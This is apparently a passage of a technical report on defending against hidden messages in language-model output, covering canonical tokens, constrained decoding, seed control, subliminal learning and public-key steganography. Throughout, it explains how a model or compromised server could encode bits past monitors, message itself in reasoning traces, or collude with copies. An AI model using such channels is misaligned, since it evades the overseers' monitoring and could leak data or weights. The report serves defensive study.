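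Retokenizing complicates training because a training program normally adjusts the model according to the exact tokens it chose, and retokenizing changes some of those tokens. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) lists this mismatch among the problems that arise when agents exchange text. Dong and Qin found that splitting about one token in 25 changed a single training update a little over half as much as replacing the whole batch of examples did. They then compared full training runs on the original tokens with runs in which they split a tenth of the tokens, more than a hundred times the natural rate. The original tokens gave higher final accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs. The average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ran from −1.2 to 3.8, so there may be no loss of accuracy even at this exaggerated rate.

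Text conversion can also go wrong for ordinary reasons. For example, software that rebuilds an agent's request to an outside tool from its parts may change the spacing or punctuation. In all nine cases that Dong and Qin constructed, the rebuilt text differed from the original.

### Generating only canonical tokens

An operator can avoid the conversion by preventing unusual splits. Two groups independently published this idea within days of each other in 2025. In the version by Chatzi and colleagues, the sampler checks each candidate token by adding it to the output so far and converting the result to text and back to tokens. If the tokens change, the sampler sets the candidate's probability to zero and scales up the rest. For example, the model can write "nobody" only as a single token. If it has written "no" and gives "body" a probability of 10 percent, the sampler rules out "body" and divides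 the other probabilities by 0.9.

Checking at each step is sufficient because, by a theorem in the same work, a non-canonical token sequence stays non-canonical whatever tokens follow it, at least for the three most common kinds of tokenizer. The check also takes little computation. The sampler puts the tokens in a random order weighted by their probabilities and takes the first one that passes, rather than testing the whole vocabulary. If 99 percent of the probability is on permitted tokens, this takes about one check per step.

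Chatzi and colleagues compared the two methods on German text. Between 5 and 29 percent of ordinary outputs were non-canonical, depending on the model and task, and the comparison used only those outputs. Scores for translation, spell checking, rephrasing and mathematics, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by at most 0.02. Each token took at most 0.003 seconds longer, on a base of about 0.02 seconds.

Vieira and colleagues proved that ruling out non-canonical tokens can only bring a model closer to the token sequences it was trained to imitate. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Wikipedia text, it reduced the average log loss per passage by about 1 percent, from 248.2 to 245.8 bits. Their fast check occasionally gives the wrong result for line breaks, and the exceptions they added to correct this sometimes let a non-canonical pair of tokens through. An operator can catch these pairs by converting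 the complete output to text and back to tokens.

Unlike retokenizing at the end, canonical generation also limits messages from a model to itself. But it runs inside the sampler, so a compromised server can skip it. An operator who worries about hidden messages from both the model and a compromised server needs canonical generation on the server and retokenization outside it.

### Capping the vocabulary

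Requiring canonical tokens still leaves the choice of words open, but allowing fewer tokens at each step narrows it. By the log₂ N rule, a free choice among 100,000 tokens can carry 16.6 bits, while a choice among eight can carry three. Many samplers have a setting called top-k that imposes such a cap by keeping only the k most probable tokens. A related setting, top-p, keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 80 percent.

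The real benefit is smaller than the fall from 16.6 bits to three, because ordinary text has much less entropy than the size of the vocabulary would allow. In the weather example, "mild", "warm", "pleasant" and "fine" had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The last column of this table gives the capacity for a sender who keeps the usual word frequencies under each cap.

| Tokens allowed | Upper limit in bits | Bits at the usual frequencies |
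|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16.6 | 1.75 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A careful sender loses nothing here until the cap drops below four. A cap that low would also make the writing more predictable and repetitive. In an example from *STEGOGUARD-LM*, the sender chose among the eight most probable tokens at each step and hid 67 bits in a fluent 67-token reply about debugging. A top-8 cap would not have removed any of these bits. Swapping synonyms in the same reply, an older technique, hid only two bits.

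Whether the cap works also depends on the sender. A compromised server can ignore it, and an inspector who sees only the text can't detect the violation. The list of the eight most probable tokens changes at every step, and computing it requires the model. A model that shapes its own probabilities can control which tokens are on the list, even with a cap of one.

A fixed list of permitted words is a stronger restriction, because anyone can check a text against it and neither the server nor the model can go beyond it. With 1,000 permitted words, each word can carry at most about 10 bits, and with 100, about 6.6. However, the model can no longer name a drug, a town or a customer that isn't on the list.

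### Limits on length and language

The total capacity of a text is the capacity per token times the number of tokens. At one bit per token, as in the debugging reply, a 256-bit encryption key takes 256 tokens. A limit of 100 tokens per reply would spread the key over three replies, so the operator must also limit the number of replies. A sender who can choose any length from 1 to 100 tokens can also convey up to 6.6 bits per reply through the length, unless the operator pads every reply to the same length.

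Limiting the length of reasoning traces reduces a model's ability. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, GPT-6 Astra could solve almost none of the mathematics problems in OpenAI's test of hidden reasoning by writing out its reasoning. Short traces also aren't necessarily safer per token, because Astra controls its trace better over short stretches.

Restricting a model to one language removes another choice that could carry a hidden message. A model that could write each sentence of its trace in any of eight languages could encode three bits per sentence through its choice of language, and human reviewers would struggle to read the result. Requiring English also reduces the number of unusual token splits, which Chatzi and colleagues found more often in less widely used languages. For Turkish and Swahili, at least 7 percent of prompts led one OpenAI model to produce identical texts with different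 token counts. Using a single language seems to reduce performance only slightly, as the Chinese company DeepSeek reported after training its R1 model, released in 2025, to keep its reasoning in one language.

### Subliminal learning

A model trained on lists of numbers written by another model can pick up that model's preferences, even though such lists seem about as restricted as useful text can get. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

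Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. They told one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loved cats and thought about them all the time. They then gave it short lists such as "545, 352, 905" and asked it to add up to ten more numbers. A filter kept only answers made up of whole numbers from 0 to 999 in the required format, which left 14,853 of 15,000. They trained a fresh copy of the model, the student, on up to 10,000 of these answers, and a second student on numbers from a teacher with no instruction about cats.

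Finally, they asked each model ten questions about its favorite animal, asking each question 200 times. The student of the cat-loving teacher answered "cat" 91.1 percent of the time. The control student did so 2.9 percent of the time and the untrained model 3.1 percent, so training on numbers alone did not produce the preference. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) separately confirmed the general finding for animal preferences in the same model, though the effects differed somewhat in size.

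The numbers-only format failed because it restricted answers to numbers but let the teacher choose which ones. Each number from 0 to 999 can carry up to log₂ 1,000, or 9.97, bits, so an answer of ten numbers can hold about 100 bits and the training set of 10,000 answers about a million. The real figures are lower because the teacher did not choose its numbers with equal probability, but naming one animal out of twenty takes only 4.3 bits. Ordinary sampling caps don't remove this excess capacity. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) studied the effect in numbers that Qwen2.5-7B generated under its default settings, which allow at most the 20 most probable tokens at each step.

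Searching for coded references doesn't address the problem well either. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a second model screened the number lists for anything related to cats, including 9 for their nine lives and 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII. This can catch references that a reader would recognize, but the preference in subliminal learning seems to lie in slight shifts in how often the teacher picks certain numbers, spread over thousands of answers.

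The main difference from a deliberate message is that the receiver has to train on the numbers and apparently has to resemble the sender closely. The teacher has no plan to send anything and no agreed code, and a person or model that only reads the numbers learns nothing about cats. Li and colleagues tested this on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. The teacher had extra outputs unrelated to the task, and the student was trained only to copy those outputs on random noise. A student that began with the same weights as the teacher recognized 75 percent of digits, while one that began with different weights recognized 9.5 percent, no better than guessing.

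A simplified version of their argument shows why the starting point matters. Write θ for the student's weights, θ_T for the teacher's, and J for the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the two sets of weights are close, a training step that brings the student's outputs nearer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by about

η JᵀJ(θ_T − θ),

where η is a small step size. The part of this change that points toward the teacher is proportional to ‖J(θ_T − θ)‖², which is never negative. Copying any output, on any subject, therefore tends to pull the student toward the teacher as a whole. The argument fits the digit networks better than the cat experiment, in which teacher and student had the same weights and differed only in their instructions.

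The number of bits in the training text poorly predicts how much of a teacher's preference transfers to the student. In another test, Li and colleagues had the cat-loving teacher answer medical questions in ordinary sentences, which use a far larger vocabulary than numbers do. After answers that mentioned cats were removed, the student trained on the rest chose "cat" in 34.3 percent of cases, compared with 90.8 percent when trained on numbers. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to random numbers exercising more of the network. The medical answers also came from only 30 different questions, which may have made them a weaker training set.

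The training method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Li and colleagues also used LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 can't establish whether the effect depends on LoRA.

Greedy decoding would remove the random choices from the teacher's answers, but it might not remove the preference. Li and colleagues report that Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few rare positions where teachers with different preferences would produce different tokens. An instruction to love cats can change which number is most probable at such a position, and greedy decoding would then produce the changed number every time. A developer would be better protected by training the student from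 a different base model than the teacher's, or by using only numbers with one correct value, such as the answers to sums.

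## What enforcing a format costs in accuracy and speed

Operators can check canonical forms and word lists on finished text, but they usually enforce a format while the model is writing, which programmers call constrained decoding. The operator describes the format in a grammar, a set of rules for building acceptable texts, or in a schema, a list of the fields in a record and the values each may take. Before each new token, a program called a parser uses the output so far to work out which tokens could still lead to an acceptable text. The sampler sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one and draws a token. These steps repeat until the sampler draws an end token, which the grammar allows only when the output is complete.

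Suppose the model is filling in a complaint's severity score and gives "7" a probability of 50 percent, "8" and "high" 20 percent each, and "about" 10 percent. The schema accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 10, so the sampler rules out "high" and "about" and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.7. This raises "7" to 71 percent and "8" to 29 percent. The entropy of the choice falls from 1.76 bits to 0.86.

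The mask limits both the model and a customer who controls the seed. A compromised server can skip the mask, just as it can skip canonical token generation, so a trusted program elsewhere also has to check the finished text.

### How masking distorts probabilities

Masking guarantees a valid output but changes how often each valid output occurs. Suppose a model writes a two-character code. The first character is equally likely to be A or B. After A, the second character has a 10 percent chance of being 1 and a 90 percent chance of being 2. After B, 1 and 2 are equally likely. The grammar allows A1, B1 and B2 but not A2.

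At the first step, both letters can still lead to a valid code, so the mask blocks neither and the sampler picks A half the time. If it picks A, the mask blocks 2 at the second step and the sampler has to write 1. A1 therefore makes up 50 percent of outputs. If the operator instead drew complete codes from the unmasked model and discarded every A2, 55 percent of the codes would remain. A1 would be 5 of those 55 percentage points, or 9.1 percent of the remaining codes.

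| Code | No mask | Masking at each step | Drawing only among valid codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5% | 50% | 9.1% |
| A2 | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| B1 | 25% | 25% | 45.5% |
| B2 | 25% | 25% | 45.5% |
| Entropy in bits | 1.73 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

In general, let p(y) be the unmasked probability of a complete output y, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the legal tokens at step t. Masking gives y the probability

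p(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

while drawing only among valid outputs divides every p(y) by the same number, the total probability of all valid outputs. The distortion arises because the product of the Zₜ differs from one output to another. It is 0.1 for A1 and 1 for B1.

To remove the distortion, the sampler would have to multiply each legal token's probability by the chance that the unmasked model would complete a valid output after choosing that token. In the example, that chance is 10 percent after A and 100 percent after B. Computing it exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical. *GrammarRL* instead trains the model with the mask on.

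Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, used 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar to train a small program to estimate the chance. On average, its full versions brought the distribution four to five times closer to the ideal one than masking did, by a standard distance measure. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with plain masking, while an older repeated-sampling method took up to 20 times as long.

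Correcting the distortion can raise or lower the capacity for a sender who keeps the usual frequencies. In the two-character example, it lowers the capacity from 1.50 to 1.35 bits. In an example from Özgü and colleagues, a five-digit binary string must be 00000 or begin with 1, and the model assigns every string the same probability. Masking produces 00000 half the time, although it is one of 17 valid strings. The correction makes all 17 equally likely and raises the entropy from 3 bits to 4.09. The upper limit is log₂ N with either method, because both allow the same set of outputs.

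### When tokens and grammar symbols don't match

A grammar describes text in symbols such as a field name, a number or a bracket, but a model's tokens often don't line up with those symbols. A token may contain only part of a symbol, or the end of one and the start of the next. In an example from Özgü and colleagues, the grammar includes the operators "bvand", "bvlshr" and "bvor", and the model has written "b" and "v" as separate tokens. The parser advances only when an operator is complete, so a second component, the lexer, has to track the unfinished operator and work out which tokens could complete it. The software has to check every token in the vocabulary this way.

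The mismatch can also cause wrong answers. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical case of a model that starts to write "89,000" where the schema allows only digits. The mask blocks the comma, which leaves the model in an unfamiliar position, and it might continue with "0000" and produce 890000 instead of 89000. A mask that checks only characters also allows the same text to be split into tokens in different ways, so the operator still has to require the canonical split.

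### Speed and gaps in the software

Constrained decoding can slow generation or speed it up, depending on the software. Geng and colleagues tested several masking programs with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on schemas for calling software functions. The table gives each program's median times.

| Software | Preparing the schema | Time to first token | Time per later token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | none | 0.10 s | 15.4 ms |
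| Guidance | under 0.01 s | 0.24 s | 6.4 ms |
| llama.cpp | 0.05 s | 0.20 s | 30.0 ms |
| Outlines | 3.48 s | 3.65 s | 30.3 ms |

Guidance was faster than the unmasked model because it fills in some stretches of text without running the model for each token.

More recent measurements show smaller delays. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The program XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by less than 4 percent. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average to prepare one, and at most 19.5 seconds, and it slowed four of the five models by 9 to 13 percent.

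A service that uses the same schema for every request can prepare it once and store the result. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) points out that preparation matters more when the grammar changes often. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) is nearly as fast as unmasked generation, but it needs separate preparation for each combination of grammar and vocabulary.

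Incomplete support for schemas may be a bigger problem for an operator who wants to block hidden messages. Geng and colleagues tested the software on 45 groups of schema features. XGrammar failed to block at least one invalid output in 38 groups, Outlines in eight, llama.cpp in seven and Guidance in one. Each gap leaves the sender a choice that the operator believes the schema has removed. These results are from early 2025 and may not apply to current versions, but they are another reason to check the finished text separately.

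### The dispute over reasoning

Early evidence suggested that strict formats make models reason worse. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested models on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of several names (Last Letter), and tracking objects as people swap them (Shuffled Objects). They compared free text with several ways of requesting JSON, including "JSON mode", a setting meant to guarantee valid JSON but not particular fields. GPT-4o-mini solved 94.6 percent of GSM8K problems in free text and 87.0 percent in JSON mode. On classification tasks, where the model picks an answer from a list, JSON mode often matched or beat free text.

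Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On Last Letter, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode reply. Because a model generates text in order, reasoning written after the answer cannot improve it. A schema can prevent this by requiring the reasoning field to come first.

Poor prompts explained another part. In *Say What You Mean*, a response from the structured-generation company .txt, Kurt found that one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran the three tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts and a reasoning field before the answer. Accuracy with the enforced format was 78 percent on GSM8K, 77 on Last Letter and 44 on Shuffled Objects, compared with 77, 73 and 41 without it.

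This result did not hold for every model. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, confirmed it for Llama 3 8B and tested GPT-4o-mini with similar prompts. Free text and an enforced schema gave similar results on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects accuracy fell from 95.1 percent in free text to 89.8 percent with the schema. When the prompt included three worked examples, accuracy fell from 92.7 to 65.9 percent. The schema allowed reasoning before the answer, so a ban on reasoning can't explain the loss.

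### Separating the request from the mask

Asking for a format seems to reduce accuracy more than enforcing it does. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, requesting JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX with and without a mask to enforce the format. Average accuracy was 61.5 percent in free text, 57.3 percent when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7 percent when a mask also enforced it. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7 to 92.2 percent. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone and three with the mask alone.

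Lee and colleagues linked the loss to shorter reasoning. In 71 percent of comparisons, the structured output was shorter than the free-form output, and answers were most likely to change from right to wrong where the length changed most. The loss also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost almost no accuracy on average when asked for a format. But when a mask enforced XML, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 percentage points, and it often wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the answer field.

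Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about masks in *Constrained Decoding*. They proved that, with the same prompt and preceding reasoning, masking can't lower the probability of a correct answer that the format allows. In the formula above, each Zₜ is at most 1, so dividing by their product never lowers a valid output's probability. In the two-character example, masking raises A1 from 5 to 50 percent and leaves B1 and B2 at 25 percent each, although B1 would be more likely in a draw among valid codes.

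One study of eleven open models found large gains from enforcing the format, partly because of how it scored answers. Gemma 2 9B scored zero on GSM8K when the prompt only requested JSON, and 86.7 percent when a mask enforced it. Without the mask, only 0.2 percent of its outputs passed the format check, which rejected even valid JSON inside code-block markers. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in invalid outputs, so better formatting alone did not raise their scores. Both studies attribute most of the loss in reasoning to the prompt.

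A mask can also correct some mistakes in content. In one case, a model correctly listed the last letters o, y, a and a but answered "oya". When a rule required exactly four letters, it answered "oyaa". This kind of rule raised Llama 3 8B's score on Last Letter from 53.6 to 71.0 percent when the model could reason freely first.

### Valid outputs with wrong values

Valid outputs can still be wrong, and a mask sometimes makes such errors more common in small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. When a mask allowed only a bare answer in JSON, validity rose from 61.5 to 100 percent, but accuracy fell from 19.7 to 11.0 percent.

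In another test, Ray asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to fill in a calendar entry. All outputs were valid with or without the mask, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5 to 48.0 percent when the mask was on. Almost all the mistakes were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, even though the schema also allowed 30.

Nguyen and colleagues' proof implies that this can happen only if the mask blocked some correct entries that the schema check accepted, or if the two runs differed in some other way. Spacing is a possible cause. The JSON Schema standard does not specify where spaces may go, so different libraries can produce different outputs from the same schema, as *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) notes. Fixing the spacing in an eight-field record removes up to 32 bits of capacity, but it may also push a small model away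 from the layout it writes most reliably. Ray's results don't show whether this happened.

Masks do better when the task is mainly to copy information into fields. In Chavan's 14 tasks, XGrammar raised the content accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 77.1 to 98.6 percent. On a receipt-reading task, masking made two other models write prices as numbers instead of text, which raised their accuracy from zero to 100 percent. The scoring was lenient, though, and an email with only "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as its body received full marks.

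Larger models also make more mistakes in content than in format. All 21 models in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) produced acceptable JSON more than 84 percent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 percent of the values right. In a test of three models on 115 audio items, enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

### Free reasoning followed by a strict answer

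The usual remedy is to let the model reason in free text and apply the format only to the final answer. Lee and colleagues tested this with two calls to the model, one to solve the problem and one to put the answer into the required format. Compared with solving and formatting in one call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and reduced it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model think in a separate trace before giving a formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 combinations and reduced it in 11.

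Using two calls instead of one helped less with writing. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, quality scores fell by 4.8 to 15.7 points with one call and by 0.5 to 7.0 points with two.

Nguyen and colleagues used a version that needs only one call. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, and the mask then enforces a short JSON answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.9 percent this way and 91.9 percent when it had to put its reasoning inside the JSON.

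But letting the model reason freely before a strict answer restores the room for hidden messages that the strict format removes. In Nguyen and colleagues' test on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the answer was a whole number from 0 to 999, which can carry at most 9.97 bits, but the model could first write up to 12,800 tokens of reasoning. At one bit per token, the rate in the debugging reply described earlier, that reasoning could hide up to 12,800 bits. Putting the reasoning in a free-text JSON field would barely reduce this capacity.

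An accomplice can read those bits if the reasoning stays in the output. The single-call version leaves it there, so a trusted program outside the server has to delete it before the answer leaves the system. An outside accomplice then gets at most 9.97 bits per answer, if the operator also controls timing and refusals. With two calls, the second model reads everything the first one wrote, including any hidden message, but can pass on only what fits in the strict answer. Deleting the reasoning afterward does not stop a model from sending messages to itself.

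None of these accuracy studies measured hidden capacity, so their results can't show how much accuracy an operator loses for each bit removed. Validity rates don't measure capacity either, because a record with a page of free text and a record with a single number can both be fully valid JSON, even though the page of text can hide far more.

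## Deterministic decoding and control of the random seed

A format limits which tokens the sampler may use, but it usually allows several at each step, and whoever chooses among them can hide a message in the choices. An operator can remove this freedom with a rule that determines every choice, such as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, or sampling from a fixed seed. The operator can publish the seed or have a trusted party draw a secret one after the customer submits the prompt.

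### What each rule leaves to each sender

A deterministic decoding rule or fixed seed constrains a compromised server only if a trusted machine draws the tokens or checks that the server sent the prescribed ones. With either safeguard, the server has one permitted output for each prompt. Its capacity to send hidden messages drops from the full entropy of the text to zero, or close to zero if uncompromised machines sometimes compute different tokens for the same prompt.

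Neither deterministic decoding nor control of the random seed stops a model from sending a message through its own probabilities. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) designed a check on servers, which they note does not defend against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behavior.

Under greedy decoding or with a public seed, a customer who has a copy of the model can predict the output and reword the prompt until it produces what they want. The operator can prevent this by drawing a secret seed after the customer submits the prompt, but the customer can still request several outputs and pass on only one. Choosing among 16 outputs can convey at most four bits (log₂ 16), so the operator also has to limit retries.

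| Rule | Compromised server, with a check | Customer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | No choice | Can test prompts in advance | No noise in its message |
| Public seed | No choice | Can test prompts in advance | Noise that a receiver can partly remove |
| Secret seed drawn after the prompt | No choice | Can only ask for retries | Noise that a receiver can't remove |

### Who should choose the seed

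*Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) showed that a sender who picks the seed can use it as a message of up to 32 bits, which a receiver can recover from the text. The operator should therefore not accept seeds from customers or from the server that runs the model. For customers who want to repeat a result, the operator can store the seed it drew and reuse it when they ask to rerun the same request.

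A secret seed must also be too long to guess. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer can try one by one, while cryptographic keys usually have 128 or 256 bits. The seed must stay secret even after the text is public, because a receiver who learns it later can remove some of the noise from the model's message. Only the machine that checks the output should get a copy.

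If the operator doesn't fully trust any single machine, two machines can draw the seed together. Each picks a random number and sends the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that neither can change its number later. They then reveal and combine the numbers, and the result is random as long as at least one machine is honest. A dishonest machine could still withhold its number to block an unfavorable result, so the operator has to treat a withheld number as an alarm, as Desmedt's warden did with invalid answers.

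### How random draws garble the model's own message

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a sampler cannot hide a message in its choice of tokens without breaking that rule. But greedy decoding also removes the random noise that would garble a message the model encodes in its probabilities. Suppose "warm" and "mild" fit equally well, so that a model with no hidden message would give each 50 percent. A model that can shift these probabilities by only ten percentage points could encode one bit by giving "warm" 60 percent for a 1 and 40 percent for a 0. Random sampling would produce the word that matches the bit 60 percent of the time, while greedy decoding would produce it every time.

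Greedy decoding turns the 60 percent into certainty. The sampler picks "warm" for every 1 and "mild" for every 0, so each choice carries a full bit. If a trusted sampler draws the word with a secret seed instead, the receiver reads the wrong bit 40 percent of the time. The capacity is then

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits per token.

The model can approach this rate by spreading each bit over many choices, so the errors average out. Sending a 256-bit encryption key would take at least 8,800 such choices, compared with 256 under greedy decoding.

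A public seed falls between the two. The sampler picks "warm" if its random number is below the probability of "warm". Numbers below 0.4 give "warm" and numbers above 0.6 give "mild", whichever bit the model is sending. The hidden bit determines the word only when the number is between 0.4 and 0.6, which happens one time in five. A receiver who knows the seed can tell which choices depended on the bit and ignore the rest, so the capacity is 0.2 bits per token, about seven times as much as with a secret seed.

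The same calculation for other shifts gives these capacities in bits per token:

| Probabilities the model can reach | Secret seed | Public seed | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1 and 49.9 percent | 0.000003 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 60 and 40 percent | 0.029 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 75 and 25 percent | 0.19 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90 and 10 percent | 0.53 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 99 and 1 percent | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1 |

These figures apply only where two tokens are about equally likely. At most positions in ordinary text, one token is much more likely than any other, and the model would have to shift the probabilities much further to change which token is selected.

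The noise gives little protection against a model that makes large shifts, such as one that puts nearly all the probability on words beginning with s. A defender can discourage large shifts by comparing the model with a trusted reference model. If the defender can read the probabilities of both, a jump from 50 to 99 percent stands out. A shift from 50 to 60 percent is also visible but harder to interpret, because two models with different training often differ that much for reasons unrelated to hidden messages.

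The text alone reveals less. Suppose honest output would use "warm" and "mild" equally often, but a model hiding a message picks whichever word it favors at that position 60 percent of the time. A defender who knows the favored word at each position still needs about 340 such choices, on average, before the text is a thousand times more probable under the 60 percent preference than under honest output. If the defender doesn't know, and an encrypted message makes the model favor each word equally often, both words still appear half the time and the text looks normal. The defender can then rerun the model from the same point in the text. If the model favors "warm" there, the word should come up about 60 times in 100 fresh draws instead of 50, and chance alone typically moves the count by about five.

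Sampling with a secret seed therefore makes comparison with a reference model more effective. The model must either shift its token probabilities enough for the comparison to reveal it or send its message very slowly. With greedy decoding, it can send a full bit by shifting a probability a tenth of a percentage point, which the comparison would almost certainly miss, so an operator who suspects the model should prefer a secret seed. Random draws also interfere with messages a model sends to itself in its reasoning trace, because the sampler picks each token before the model reads it.

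### Hidden messages without shared randomness

Keeping the seed secret denies the sender and receiver a source of shared random numbers. Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, proved that two parties with a shared key can exchange messages the warden can't detect. Keeping the seed secret does not by itself establish the broader claim that parties who share no secret can't do so. The argument for that claim is that if the receiver decodes the message using only public information, the warden can do the same.

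In public-key encryption, the receiver creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the receiver can decrypt it, using the private key. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* notes that public-key steganography was widely thought impossible, and shows how to do it. Von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography* later gave the first protocols with security proofs.

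In such a protocol, the sender encrypts the message with the receiver's public key, using a method whose output looks like random bits, and hides those bits in ordinary-looking text. The warden may know the public key and the hiding method and may extract the bits. But extracting bits from text with no hidden message also yields random-looking bits, so the warden can't tell whether there is a message. The sender must be able to sample ordinary text but doesn't need to know the exact probabilities of the samples.

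Von Ahn and Hopper also proved that two parties can agree on a secret key through ordinary-looking messages if a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as experts believe. Even if an operator ensures that two systems start without a shared secret, the systems may establish one later if both can send messages.

Copies of a model also have the same weights, so they tend to make the same guesses about what the other will do. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024) tested this by asking GPT-4 to settle on a complex encoding scheme with a copy of itself, without communicating. The copies agreed 20 percent of the time with greedy decoding and 16 percent at temperature 1. GPT-4 is now an old model, and agreeing on a code is easier than using it to hide a message well. Different models may also develop a code over time. *Despite Instructions* (2026) found that agents without a codebook can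 learn to communicate covertly through repeated interaction.

The claim does hold under stronger assumptions. One is that the warden has unlimited computing power and could break the encryption. Von Ahn and Hopper note that public-key steganography is impossible against such a warden, but no real defender has unlimited computing power. A more practical assumption is that the warden knows everything the receiver knows, including the weights, the prompts and all earlier messages, and that the receiver has no private key and no way to create one. The warden can then use any decoding method the receiver can, but still has to find it. A developer who monitors two copies of its own model may come close to this position, but someone who sees only the copies' messages does not.

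Encrypting a message is easier for a compromised server than for a model without tools. The server can run encryption software, while the model would have to encrypt the message within its own computation, because a monitor could see any steps it wrote out.

An operator can also avoid relying on the claim by interfering with the messages. Anderson says that one of the most important factors in the security of hidden communication is whether a censor can add noise or can only allow or block whole messages. Von Ahn and Hopper prove security only against a warden who tries to detect hidden messages, and they stress that their protocols don't withstand one who disrupts them. Their protocols also require ordinary messages to have some minimum entropy. A trusted sampler stops a compromised server from choosing the text, and a canonical output leaves no entropy in the wording, so both defenses still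 work when the receiver has a private key.

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta et al., 2026) supports restricting messages instead of relying on monitoring. Its experiment used an assistant that reads private incident records and tells an outside agent which of 16 routes each incident should take. The paper proves that, even without a shared key, the exact frequency of every message is not enough to determine how much private information the messages reveal. A monitor also needs data on which record led to which message. A program that reduced each message to a standard name for the route left all the receiver's decisions unchanged. It limited what the message could reveal about a private yes-or-no fact to 0.028 bits, even if the sender and receiver shared a key.

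### Why the same seed can give different text

Neither a fixed seed nor greedy decoding guarantees the same text every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that Qwen3-235B produced 80 different responses when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

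The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets zero, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If it starts with 10²⁰, subtracts 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens gets the higher score.

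A model can give different outputs for the same prompt even with deterministic decoding, mainly because the server processes requests from many customers together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. The programs that run on the graphics processor, called kernels, divide up the work differently for different batch sizes, which can change the results. A common explanation is that graphics processors do many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this isn't the main cause, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result.

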